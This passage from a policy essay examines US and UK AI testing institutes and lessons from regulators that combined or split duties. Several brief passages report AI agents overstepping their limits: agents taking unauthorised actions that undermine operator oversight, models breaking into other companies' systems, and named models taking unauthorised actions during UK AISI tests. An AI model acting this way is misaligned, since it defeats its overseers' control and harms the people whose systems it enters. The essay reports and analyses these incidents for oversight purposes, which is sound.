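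Under these agreements, experts from across government can take part in the tests and advise the centre through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements support testing in classified environments, although the mission statement gives the centre the lead only on unclassified evaluations. That suggests its national-security work was growing.

Industry approved of the centre. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, called it the right part of government to handle evaluation and bring companies together "on a voluntary basis". His praise is only modest evidence of the centre's quality, because companies have reason to prefer a tester that cannot give them orders.

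### What the centre stopped publishing

In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to a newspaper that cited several people familiar with the matter. A November Associated Press report published by ABC News stated as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Congress had started asking in August why the centre had stopped.

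The centre published its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and in the same month assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with UK AISI. It issued guidance on incidents in October. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on the centre's draft advice about uplift studies.

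The public seems to have lost full reports on American models. The GLM-5.2 assessment still gives scores for three of them as comparisons, but someone who wants to know whether a leading American model has adequate safeguards learns much less from those scores than from a report about that model.

This pattern may simply reflect confidentiality. The centre can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish whatever it finds, whereas an American developer that hands over an unreleased model will expect discretion. The pattern may also reflect the centre's duty to promote American technology, which gives it little reason to publicise that technology's faults. The centre's treatment of American models already on sale would test these explanations, because it can examine those models without special access from the developer. If it publishes nothing about them either, confidentiality before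 release cannot be the whole reason.

The October guidance shows what a combined centre can do well. The centre wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber security agency (CISA). It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. One of its examples is an agent that makes unauthorised financial transactions, which could happen at a bank as easily as in a laboratory.

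The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. It advises operators to give agents only the access they need, to restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible, and to expect that agents will often find and exploit security weaknesses. After an incident, operators should notify the government and share information publicly. The Australian and British institutes also work on agents that exceed their limits, but this guide gives banks and frontier developers the same definitions.

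### Decisions taken elsewhere

The centre was not the main authority in the government's new system for frontier models. The June executive order set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The director of the NSA helps set the threshold for these abilities and decides which models exceed it. Participating developers are then asked to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it.

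The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, to check the assessments, and NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The extra check would take time and money, though these centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. The check would also separate assessors from those who review them in the classified system, much as ordinary assurance separates certifiers from accreditors.

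The strongest government action of the year used export controls rather than a testing law. In June the Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company said it would disable both for all customers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that by 1 July the department had given permission to restore them.

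张 reported in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* that the restrictions ended after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plan, and that CAISI did not play a central part. If so, the Commerce Department took two leading models off the market without relying much on CAISI, its own model-testing centre. CAISI was also missing from the list of agencies in Gold Eagle, a July plan for a clearing house on software vulnerabilities.

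In early August the White House finalized its voluntary hacking tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). A White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report results.

Three months later that was still largely secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents for the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and then reached an agreement with the administration in September. Some secrecy about the test questions is sensible, but the case is much weaker for hiding the basic rules, such as who sees a result and what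 happens after a bad one.

### Two directors and a move to the White House

The administration appointed Collin Burns as director in April, but he lasted less than a week. 张 cites a *Washington Post* report in which unnamed people said officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) attributes the news to a Commerce Department spokesperson who spoke to Reuters. Neither Fall nor the department had given a reason when 张 wrote. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing the job as well as his own.

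The centre's name changed again in the autumn, to CAISSI, after an order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). Unlike the 2025 change, which altered the centre's purpose, this one appears to have altered only its terminology.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If that is right, the White House was already involved in running the centre in April, when Burns arrived and left, and well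 before the reported instruction to stop publishing.

The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which CAISSI staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. The direction of change is the same in both accounts, but its form differs. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but confirmed that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force. Trump has also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

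### Independence or influence

Critics worry that officials close to the president could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy on such powerful technology. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. The White House official quoted in October gave a more practical reason, saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor.

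The argument for influence deserves some weight, because a test result has little value if the people deciding on a release never see it. By 张's account, that was nearly the case in June. But testers can send results to the White House without working for it. A bank's auditor sends findings to the board, and the audit would lose much of its value if the board could rewrite them. The critics have the better case as long as the centre has no protected right to publish, though there is no public evidence yet that anyone has changed a finding.

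### What caused the trouble

A lack of money is the simplest explanation. ABC News reports that the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do the work the AI Action Plan assigns it. The two budget figures may cover different things, but even the higher one is less than a fifth of that estimate.

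The largest laboratory uplift trial cost $1.9 million, so running two a year, as one of its authors proposes, would use 38% of the centre's $10 million allocation. The centre can much more easily afford to write advice on uplift studies than to run them. A small budget also makes it harder to do both jobs, because engineers working on standards are not available for weapons tests. But lack of money does not explain withholding a finished report, which saves almost nothing, or why a director would leave within days.

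Political control explains those events better. It fits the reported reason for Burns's departure, the reported limit on publication and the move towards the White House. But the most important parts of the story come from anonymous sources. Their accounts are more credible because several news organisations carried them and they support the same conclusion, though some of the sources may have been on the losing side of an argument.

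Because no statute established the centre, successive administrations could easily change its name, duties and reporting lines without a vote in Congress. The bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026 would establish it in law, but both chambers would still need to pass the bill and the president would need to sign it. A statute would help only if it did more than confirm that the centre exists. The useful provisions would be a fixed term for the director, a duty to publish what can safely be public, and a guaranteed budget.

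The double mission was probably not the main cause of what happened to the centre. If it had been, there should be signs that commercial work was softening or crowding out the security work. The silence about American models could be such a sign, but confidentiality or political pressure could also explain it. A centre that only tested frontier models would have been just as attractive to a White House that wanted control of frontier policy, and just as exposed to the White House's quarrel with Anthropic.

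NIST's other AI work offers a rough comparison because it was under the same agency and president as the centre. In July and August, while the centre was losing a director and facing questions from Congress, NIST staff outside the centre launched the AI Technology Evaluation, published the TEVV-Athlon draft and joined the Genesis Mission. The turmoil was concentrated on frontier models, and NIST's work on ordinary products may have escaped it because most of that work was done outside the centre.

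## What does the record of other regulators show?

The experience of one American office in one turbulent year is weak evidence about whether a single body can do two jobs. Governments have combined and split regulators for much longer in nuclear power, offshore drilling and banking, often just after a disaster. Economists also have a theory of when one person should have two tasks, which helps identify what to look for in these cases.

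### One agent, two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use teachers as an example. Standardised tests measure basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers have a reason to neglect what the tests miss. A good measure of one part of a job can therefore do harm when there is no good measure of the rest.

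Suppose an official divides effort between two tasks, e₁ and e₂. The first is easy to measure, and each unit of effort on it earns the official a reward of 10. The second is harder to measure and earns only 6 per unit. The personal cost of the work depends on total effort, so the official tries to maximise

10e₁ + 6e₂ − (e₁ + e₂)²/2

An extra unit of effort is equally burdensome on either task, so the official puts all their effort into the one with the higher reward. The burden of one more unit rises in proportion to total effort and reaches 10 at 10 units. The official therefore puts 10 units into the first task and none into the second, even if the public values the second task more.

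If a separate official with the same effort costs takes over the second task, that official supplies 6 units. Total effort rises from 10 to 16, but the second official adds capacity and raises the total effort cost from 50 to 68. A fairer comparison would give the combined office a second official too. With the same rewards, both would work only on the first task and together supply 20 units. Compared with that office, the split gives the public 6 more units of the second task and 10 fewer of the first, which may or may not be better overall.

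Superiors could instead change the rewards. If each task earned 6, a single official would supply 6 units in total and be willing to divide them as instructed. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer could measure part of their output.

The result can reverse when work on one task makes the other easier. Multiplied out, the cost in the example is e₁²/2 + e₂²/2 + e₁e₂, and the last term means that work on either task makes the other harder. If the last term were −e₁e₂/2 instead, a single official would supply about 17 units to the first task and 15 to the second. Two separate officials would still supply only 10 and 6, because neither benefits from the other's work.

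In one part of their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider tasks that compete for effort and don't help each other. They find that each task should have one person responsible for it. They would also group the tasks by how easy they are to measure, and give stronger rewards to whoever has the easily measured ones. They admit that this exaggerates an employer's freedom to group tasks, since a worker making a product can't leave its quality to someone else.

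### From workers to agencies

Agencies are rarely paid by results, but their leaders care about budgets, reputations and their next jobs. According to *The economics of career concerns, part II*, officials have weaker incentives when their agency has several missions, and weaker still when those missions are "fuzzy", meaning outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) extend the discussion to how best to group tasks, and legal scholars have used their work to argue that agencies do better with a core mission.

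Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure when it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if the agency's staff want exactly what Congress wants and no industry has captured them. But Biber thinks splitting agencies has limited use as a remedy. If separate agencies managed logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, somebody would have to coordinate them, and the coordinator would face the same conflict between goals.

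Biber describes several other remedies. Congress can take a decision back from an agency, as it did in 1964 when it reserved for itself the power to designate wilderness areas. It can make an agency study the neglected goal, which may lead the agency to hire people who care about it. It can also ask a second agency to watch the first, either by commenting on its decisions or by making binding rulings. Binding rulings put more pressure on the first agency but lead to more disputes and lawsuits.

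### Nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. After years of complaints that its safety programmes were too weak, Congress split the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, while research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, even though Congress had removed the conflict from its formal structure. Five years may have been too short for a fair test of the reform, because a new regulator usually inherits its staff from the old one.

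Until the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Critics said this made the regulator reluctant to supervise plants strictly. Within months of the disaster, the government decided to move nuclear regulation out of the ministry. The United States had adopted almost the same remedy in 1974. The speed of Japan's decision shows how strongly politicians believed in the remedy, but does not show whether it was the right one.

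### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) is a better test, because researchers have studied it closely and the government has split it up and since put much of it back together. The US Department of the Interior, which manages federal land, set up MMS in 1982, mainly to improve how the government collected payments from oil companies. The previous collector, a scientific agency, had reportedly lost the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. MMS collected the money, leased areas of seabed to oil companies and regulated the safety of their drilling.

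On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A month later, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would divide the Minerals Management Service into three agencies because its missions conflicted.

Many commentators agreed with him. Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, accused the agency of issuing drilling permits in violation of its own regulations and granting hundreds of exemptions. The independent commission on the disaster also found dangerous conflicts of interest in having one agency handle both leasing and safety, according to *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement by the environmental group NRDC. But as the Union of Concerned Scientists notes, the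 same commission called the failure of industry management the "clear root cause".

Christopher Carrigan, an American scholar of regulation, disputes much of the usual account. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) summarises his argument about combining revenue collection and safety regulation in one agency. The revenue staff worked in Colorado, while the drilling regulators were in a separate unit and worked mostly near the Gulf. The agency's scandals, in which employees accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry, largely involved the revenue unit. The two units also struggled to exchange data on oil production, which harmed revenue collection. So if combining the two jobs harmed either one, it was probably revenue collection.

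Leasing and safety were much closer, in the same unit and often the same offices. Here Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, puts more weight on pressure from outside the agency. In 1995 Congress reduced the payments due on oil from deep water, although the technology for drilling there safely did not yet exist. Later laws and two presidents encouraged more drilling. Carrigan also counted the congressional hearings at which staff of the agency or its successors testified, though a hearing can cover several topics.

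| Period | All hearings | Leasing | Environment | Regulation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1995 | 77 | 25 | 41 | 22 | 24 |
| 1996–2009 | 41 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 20 |
| 2010 | 14 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| 2011 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2012 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the 14 years before the disaster, Congress held only one hearing that discussed regulation substantially, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Public opinion had also shifted. In 1990 Americans preferred protecting the environment to economic growth by almost four to one, but by early 2010 they favored growth by 15 percentage points. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post on the disaster, argues that members of Congress from the Gulf region expected the agency to issue permits quickly.

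The hearings show what Congress asked about but don't measure how carefully inspectors worked, so they can't clear the agency. Outside pressure doesn't rule out a fault in the agency's structure either. In a review of Carrigan's book, the GW Regulatory Studies Center explains that pressure to drill was effective largely because safety staff worked so closely with the staff who leased the seabed. Carrigan makes a strong case against separating revenue from safety, but his evidence on leasing and safety gives some support to the people he criticises.

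### A split, then a merger

The split itself changed little. The revenue unit became a separate office almost intact in October 2010, and the leasing and safety bureaus followed a year later. Those two bureaus kept sharing a computer system and a New Orleans office. Officials identified 49 points at which the bureaus depended on each other, and one official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems.

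Other reforms probably mattered more. The government required more testing of the equipment that prevents blowouts, made oil companies adopt safety-management plans and asked Congress for more money for supervision. These changes came at about the same time as the split, so any later improvement in safety could not show that the split worked. Carrigan sees one accidental benefit in how little the reorganisation did, because it satisfied the demand for action without committing the country to a structure chosen in a panic.

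In April 2026 the Trump administration began to reverse the split. The Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would combine the leasing and safety bureaus in a new Marine Minerals Administration, to improve coordination while keeping existing protections. It also expected the merger to speed up drilling permits (Newsday, 2026). *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists objected that the change undid key reforms made after the disaster.

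The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that created the new agency, reunites only the leasing and safety bureaus. By Carrigan's own analysis, leasing put safety at more risk than revenue collection did. The merger has therefore restored the more dangerous combination, under an administration that wants faster permits. It also leaves out the revenue collectors, and giving them better information would have been the main benefit of a full merger.

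Carrigan described a cycle in which politicians combine agencies to improve coordination, split them after a failure, and combine them again once poor coordination becomes the more visible problem.

### Evidence from many agencies

Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) also compares many US federal agencies. Regulators that had other important functions generally did worse at meeting their performance goals than agencies that only regulated or had no significant regulatory role. Their employees were less sure how their work contributed to the agency's goals, which explained part of the difference. But these regulators still did significantly worse after Carrigan controlled for this.

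Carrigan's explanation is that agencies try to manage conflicting goals by separating the internal groups responsible for them, which makes each group's purpose clearer but stops the groups from helping one another. An agency can then end up with the disadvantages of combining functions and few of the benefits. Carrigan still concludes that combining functions can be better than dividing them when the work needs close coordination, even if the goals conflict.

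The comparison has limits because Congress does not assign functions at random. It may give an agency several because the problem is already difficult. An agency's success also depends on how demanding its goals are. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018) reports more generally that agencies with more programmes perform worse. This finding is probably more relevant to AI than the 2017 comparison, which concerns regulators with non-regulatory work, because most AI institutes are not regulators.

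### Two kinds of protection

Promoting an industry can conflict directly with regulating it, since a safety rule may stop drilling that a leasing office wants. Protecting people from two different harms doesn't create the same conflict. For example, a regulator that checks whether a bank is solvent and whether it cheats its customers is restraining the bank in both cases.

The two kinds of protection still compete for attention and sometimes conflict. A bank that mis-sells insurance earns more, which may at first make it look safer. Mis-sold payment protection insurance inflated British banks' profits for a time, but the banks later paid customers more than £38 billion in compensation.

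Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, several American agencies were responsible for both keeping banks sound and protecting their customers. Lawmakers concluded that these agencies had neglected customers to concentrate on their core work. In 2010 Congress moved many of the consumer duties to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but the Federal Reserve's board cannot review its rules, enforcement or budget.

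Congress rejected a second separation in the same law. Critics wanted to take bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, saying it might hide problems at banks to cover up its monetary policy mistakes. Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker, who had both led it, replied that supervising banks gave it knowledge it needed as a central bank. The Federal Reserve kept the job and gained a vice chair for supervision. Much as the theory recommends, Congress separated work it thought was being neglected but kept tasks together where one informed the other.

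The new bureau had its own staff, a single purpose and a budget of more than $350 million within little more than a year. That focus also made it easy to attack. In February 2025 the Trump administration told its staff to stop most of their work, and later that year Congress cut its funding cap by almost half. Consumer protection might have attracted less hostility inside a large bank regulator, but it might also have continued to receive less attention.

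### Twin peaks in Australia and Britain

The "twin peaks" design makes one regulator responsible for the soundness of financial firms and a second responsible for how those firms treat customers. Michael Taylor, a former Bank of England official, proposed it in 1995, and Australia adopted it in 1998. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority checks that banks and insurers can meet their obligations, while the Australian Securities and Investments Commission polices their conduct.

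Britain, by contrast, gave both jobs to a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority. In 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank whose weakness the authority had failed to deal with. The authority's Turner Review concluded in 2009 that, with hindsight, the regulator had focused too much on conduct. American bank regulators had focused too little on it, so either job can suffer when one regulator does both.

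In 2013 Britain adopted its own version of twin peaks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA supervises conduct. The law requires them to coordinate, but it lets the prudential regulator block an FCA action that would threaten financial stability. Parliament therefore decided in advance that stability takes priority over conduct in an emergency.

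The evidence that twin peaks works better is suggestive at most. Australia came through the crisis without the failure of a major bank, but it also had a government guarantee of deposits and strong Chinese demand for its minerals. Having a dedicated conduct regulator also did not prevent misconduct. A royal commission reported in 2019 that Australian financial firms had charged customers for services they never received, including some customers who had died, and that the conduct regulator had been too reluctant to go to court. The commission still recommended keeping twin peaks, but said the law should require the two regulators to cooperate and share information.

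### The closest match to AI

AI assurance and catastrophic-risk work are both forms of protection, so finance is a better guide than nuclear power or oil. The warnings from those two industries apply to an AI body's promotional work, such as the EU AI Office's efforts to increase adoption or the US centre's duty to defend American companies abroad. A government worried by the Atomic Energy Commission's record should first move promotion out of the AI body, because separating the two kinds of testers would not remove the conflict between promotion and protection.

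Finance is still an imperfect guide. Britain's two financial regulators supervise the same banks, and each has legal powers and charges fees to the firms it oversees. In AI, commercial assurance and catastrophic-risk work concern different companies, and most safety institutes have no power to compel either group. Making such an institute separate would clarify its purpose without giving it that power.

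The two jobs are also connected differently in AI than in banking. A bank can become more profitable by treating customers badly, but a developer does not make a model safer against weapons misuse by letting it give customers the wrong overdraft fees. The AI jobs compete mainly for engineers, money and ministers' attention, as in the simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. They also share software and methods for detecting cheating, as in the version where work on one task makes the other easier, and nobody has measured whether the competition or the sharing has the larger effect.

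Banks fail and customers complain often enough that a government eventually discovers which job its regulator neglected, but an AI institute could neglect catastrophic risk for years without any visible sign. The theory suggests that a combined AI body would favour assurance, whose results are easier to count, but only if its rewards depend on those results. In Britain, UK AISI gets far more public money than AI measurement does, so the larger reward seems to go to the job that is harder to measure, and a combined body might well neglect assurance instead.

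## Where do the two jobs conflict inside one institution?

A government could still combine AI assurance and catastrophic-risk work in one institute, as Japan and Australia have at least partly done. Such an institute has to manage conflicts over access to models, publication, standards of proof, staff and reputation. Much of the evidence comes from Britain, because UK AISI studies some everyday harms as well as weapons and hacking, and has published a good deal about how it works.

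### Access that a developer can withdraw

An institute that needs a developer's permission to test the developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Commercial auditors face a similar temptation because their clients pay them. But a financial regulator can demand a bank's records if an audit looks too lenient, while nobody in Britain has a comparable power over frontier models.

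*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the AI Security Institute (AISI) was renamed in 2025, describes an independent evaluator as a "constructive partner" to developers. AISI staff wanted regular technical discussions with each company's own testers. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers safeguard testing and research on societal resilience. Testers can learn a lot by working closely with developers, but people who rely on their evaluations may doubt their independence.

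AISI's publications give mixed evidence on whether it holds back. After agents took unauthorised actions during its tests in July, it named the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). If AISI were afraid of developers, it would have left the names out. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was more discreet, pooling results and not aiming to compare developers. The report's summary doesn't name the two systems that differed so widely in their resistance to jailbreaks, though a company choosing between them would want to know which one resisted better.

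The best argument for the voluntary approach is that developers fix what the institute finds. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA, a think tank. If the institute could also have fined OpenAI, the company might have given it later or more limited access to the model. But a good institute and a timid one would both be likely to let developers fix problems privately and then say nothing in public, so outsiders can't easily tell which they have.

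Ministers are under the same pressure. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing because Britain could lose access to foreign technology by acting alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The EU took powers to require testing in August, so the next year or two should show whether developers withhold models from places where testing is mandatory.

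One remedy is to put testing and enforcement in separate institutions. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. UK AISI could then remain the technical partner while the regulator handled enforcement.

American aviation has had a firewall since 1976. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. The regulator generally can't use a report to punish its author, except in cases of accidents or crimes. This would be harder to copy in AI, where there are so few frontier developers that removing a name hides very little. The Federation of American Scientists points to a different precedent, FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services. Outside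 assessors examine a service and report their findings to government agencies, which decide whether to authorise it.

### Results that buyers need and attackers could use

A bank choosing a model wants full results that name the models tested, but a tester who finds that a model gives real help with making a nerve agent should tell the developer and very few other people. UK AISI restricts findings to staff who need them and gives each major developer and each pre-release test a code name. Its public research plan omits the details of its work on dual-use science, which has both useful and dangerous applications.

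Keeping dangerous results secret can deprive buyers of harmless ones. If an institute published a report on every model except those with a dangerous flaw, attackers would soon learn that a missing report meant a dangerous flaw. To avoid revealing this, the institute would have to withhold some harmless reports too.

An institute also loses influence when it withholds its results. The then technology secretary said that other countries became interested in working with UK AISI after it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Most of what a buyer needs, such as error rates or how often an agent cheats, is safe to publish. A combined body could publish those results on a fixed timetable for every model and keep its weapons findings in a separate series, so that a gap in one would reveal nothing about the other.

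Software security researchers handle dangerous findings with a compromise in which they tell the maker about a flaw, wait for a repair and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days for the repair. An AI institute could likewise publish a jailbreak once the developer has fixed it, but this approach would not work for a weakness in a model that people have already downloaded, or for instructions that would help a weapon-maker regardless of which model wrote them.

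An institution can usually publish the rules of a test even if it has to keep the result secret. UK AISI writes its methods and a draft report before it receives a model, which makes it harder to change the test after seeing the results. Publishing the harmless parts of those plans would let outsiders check this. NIST already publishes the tasks and scores in its AI Technology Evaluation while keeping the questions secret. The White House, by contrast, showed its framework for testing frontier models only to the participating companies, according to TMD, a news publication. Those companies can therefore prepare for the tests, but their customers can't judge what passing means. The American centre has also reportedly stopped publishing reports, which is a separate issue.

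### How much proof is enough

The bank's auditor can wait for 500 dialogues before reaching a conclusion, but someone testing for catastrophic risk has to advise ministers before anyone has seen the harm, and usually without a failure rate.

A calculation shows why the two need different standards. If a delay costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is greater than C/L. If a month's delay to the bank's agent costs £1 million and a faulty launch would cost £2 million, the bank should wait only when a faulty launch is more likely than not. For a frontier model, if the delay costs £500 million and would prevent a catastrophe costing £1 trillion, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

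*Big bang, low bar* defends this way of thinking against a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The principle is sound, but applying it requires a probability, which test results can't yet supply. It would also justify delay in response to almost any scenario if the imagined loss were large enough. It is more convincing as a reason to investigate something than to ban it.

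UK AISI's testing plan fits that reading, since little evidence is needed to start looking and more is needed before anyone asks for a release to stop. Automated tests take a few days. A worrying result leads to a week or two of manual work, and a very worrying one leads to several weeks of work with outside experts and perhaps an uplift study. The institute also planned to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold.

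When one institution does both jobs, its managers may apply the standard of proof they know best to both. An office used to product tests might withhold a weapons warning until it had a failure rate, which it may never get. An office used to catastrophic risks might accuse an employer of biased hiring on suspicion alone. Courts manage a similar conflict, since the same judge may decide a civil case on the balance of probabilities and a criminal case beyond reasonable doubt. This is probably the easiest of the conflicts to manage, if every report states which standard it used.

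### Urgent work and slow work

The British government's October 2026 security plans included new arrangements for responding to AI incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). UK AISI also had its own July incident to investigate. With so few technical staff, it probably has to take people off existing work for each new job.

Interruptions harm some work more than other work. Staff can rerun a benchmark next month, but if they leave a four-week trial in its second week, they may lose the trial. Studies of people and of how a product affects its users over time tend to be slow, so an institute with frequent emergencies may gradually do fewer of these studies without anyone deciding that it should.

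UK AISI doesn't publish how its staff divide their time, so the evidence for such a drift is indirect, and some of it counts against it. The institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, lists work on society's resilience to AI as a new activity for 2025. Security priorities did not stop that programme from starting, but the institute was well funded at the time, and a budget cut would be a harder test.

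UK AISI gets some protection from separate budgets. It has a Challenge Fund for outside researchers, and the government pays for research on keeping AI under control through another programme, the Alignment Project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). One of the institute's grants went to a Dublin laboratory to study the design of AI companion apps, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant*. Another helped pay for a survey of 2,000 British adults on their use of chatbots, and the Oxford Internet Institute notes that the views in it are the researchers' own. A manager can't reassign a university's staff to an emergency, but a minister can still close the fund the following year, much as Congress cut the American consumer finance bureau's protected funding.

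### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The *Nature* editorial made a broader claim about competition, that warnings of an AI apocalypse distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British.

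Researchers randomly assigned participants to read five news items about either existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

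The items about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's ability to cause such harm rose by 0.28 in February 2024 and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose slightly, though the June increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In May, ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, the result closest to a distraction effect. The drop narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

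This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which frightening headlines make people care less about bias. But it covers only one sitting with five short items, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

It also can't settle how an agency spends its budget, because a participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but money spent on one isn't available for the other. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to a budget decision, but based their conclusion on the separate ratings. Officials also answer to ministers, who respond to incidents, allies and companies as well as to the public, so the office that studies biased hiring could close even if people remained just as worried about it.

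Britain's bias competition closed soon after UK AISI stopped working on bias, but the competition cost less than 1% of the institute's annual funding, so politics explains its end better than a shortage of money. Fear of catastrophe has also brought the institute money that it now spends on everyday harms.

### Everyday harms at a security institute

UK AISI's largest projects of this kind are about persuasion and emotional reliance. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a study by the institute and the University of Oxford, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make it warmer or colder. The warmest of their five versions expressed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was detached. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each,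 and the participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Users of the warm versions also reported feeling 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will come to want the AI more while liking it less.

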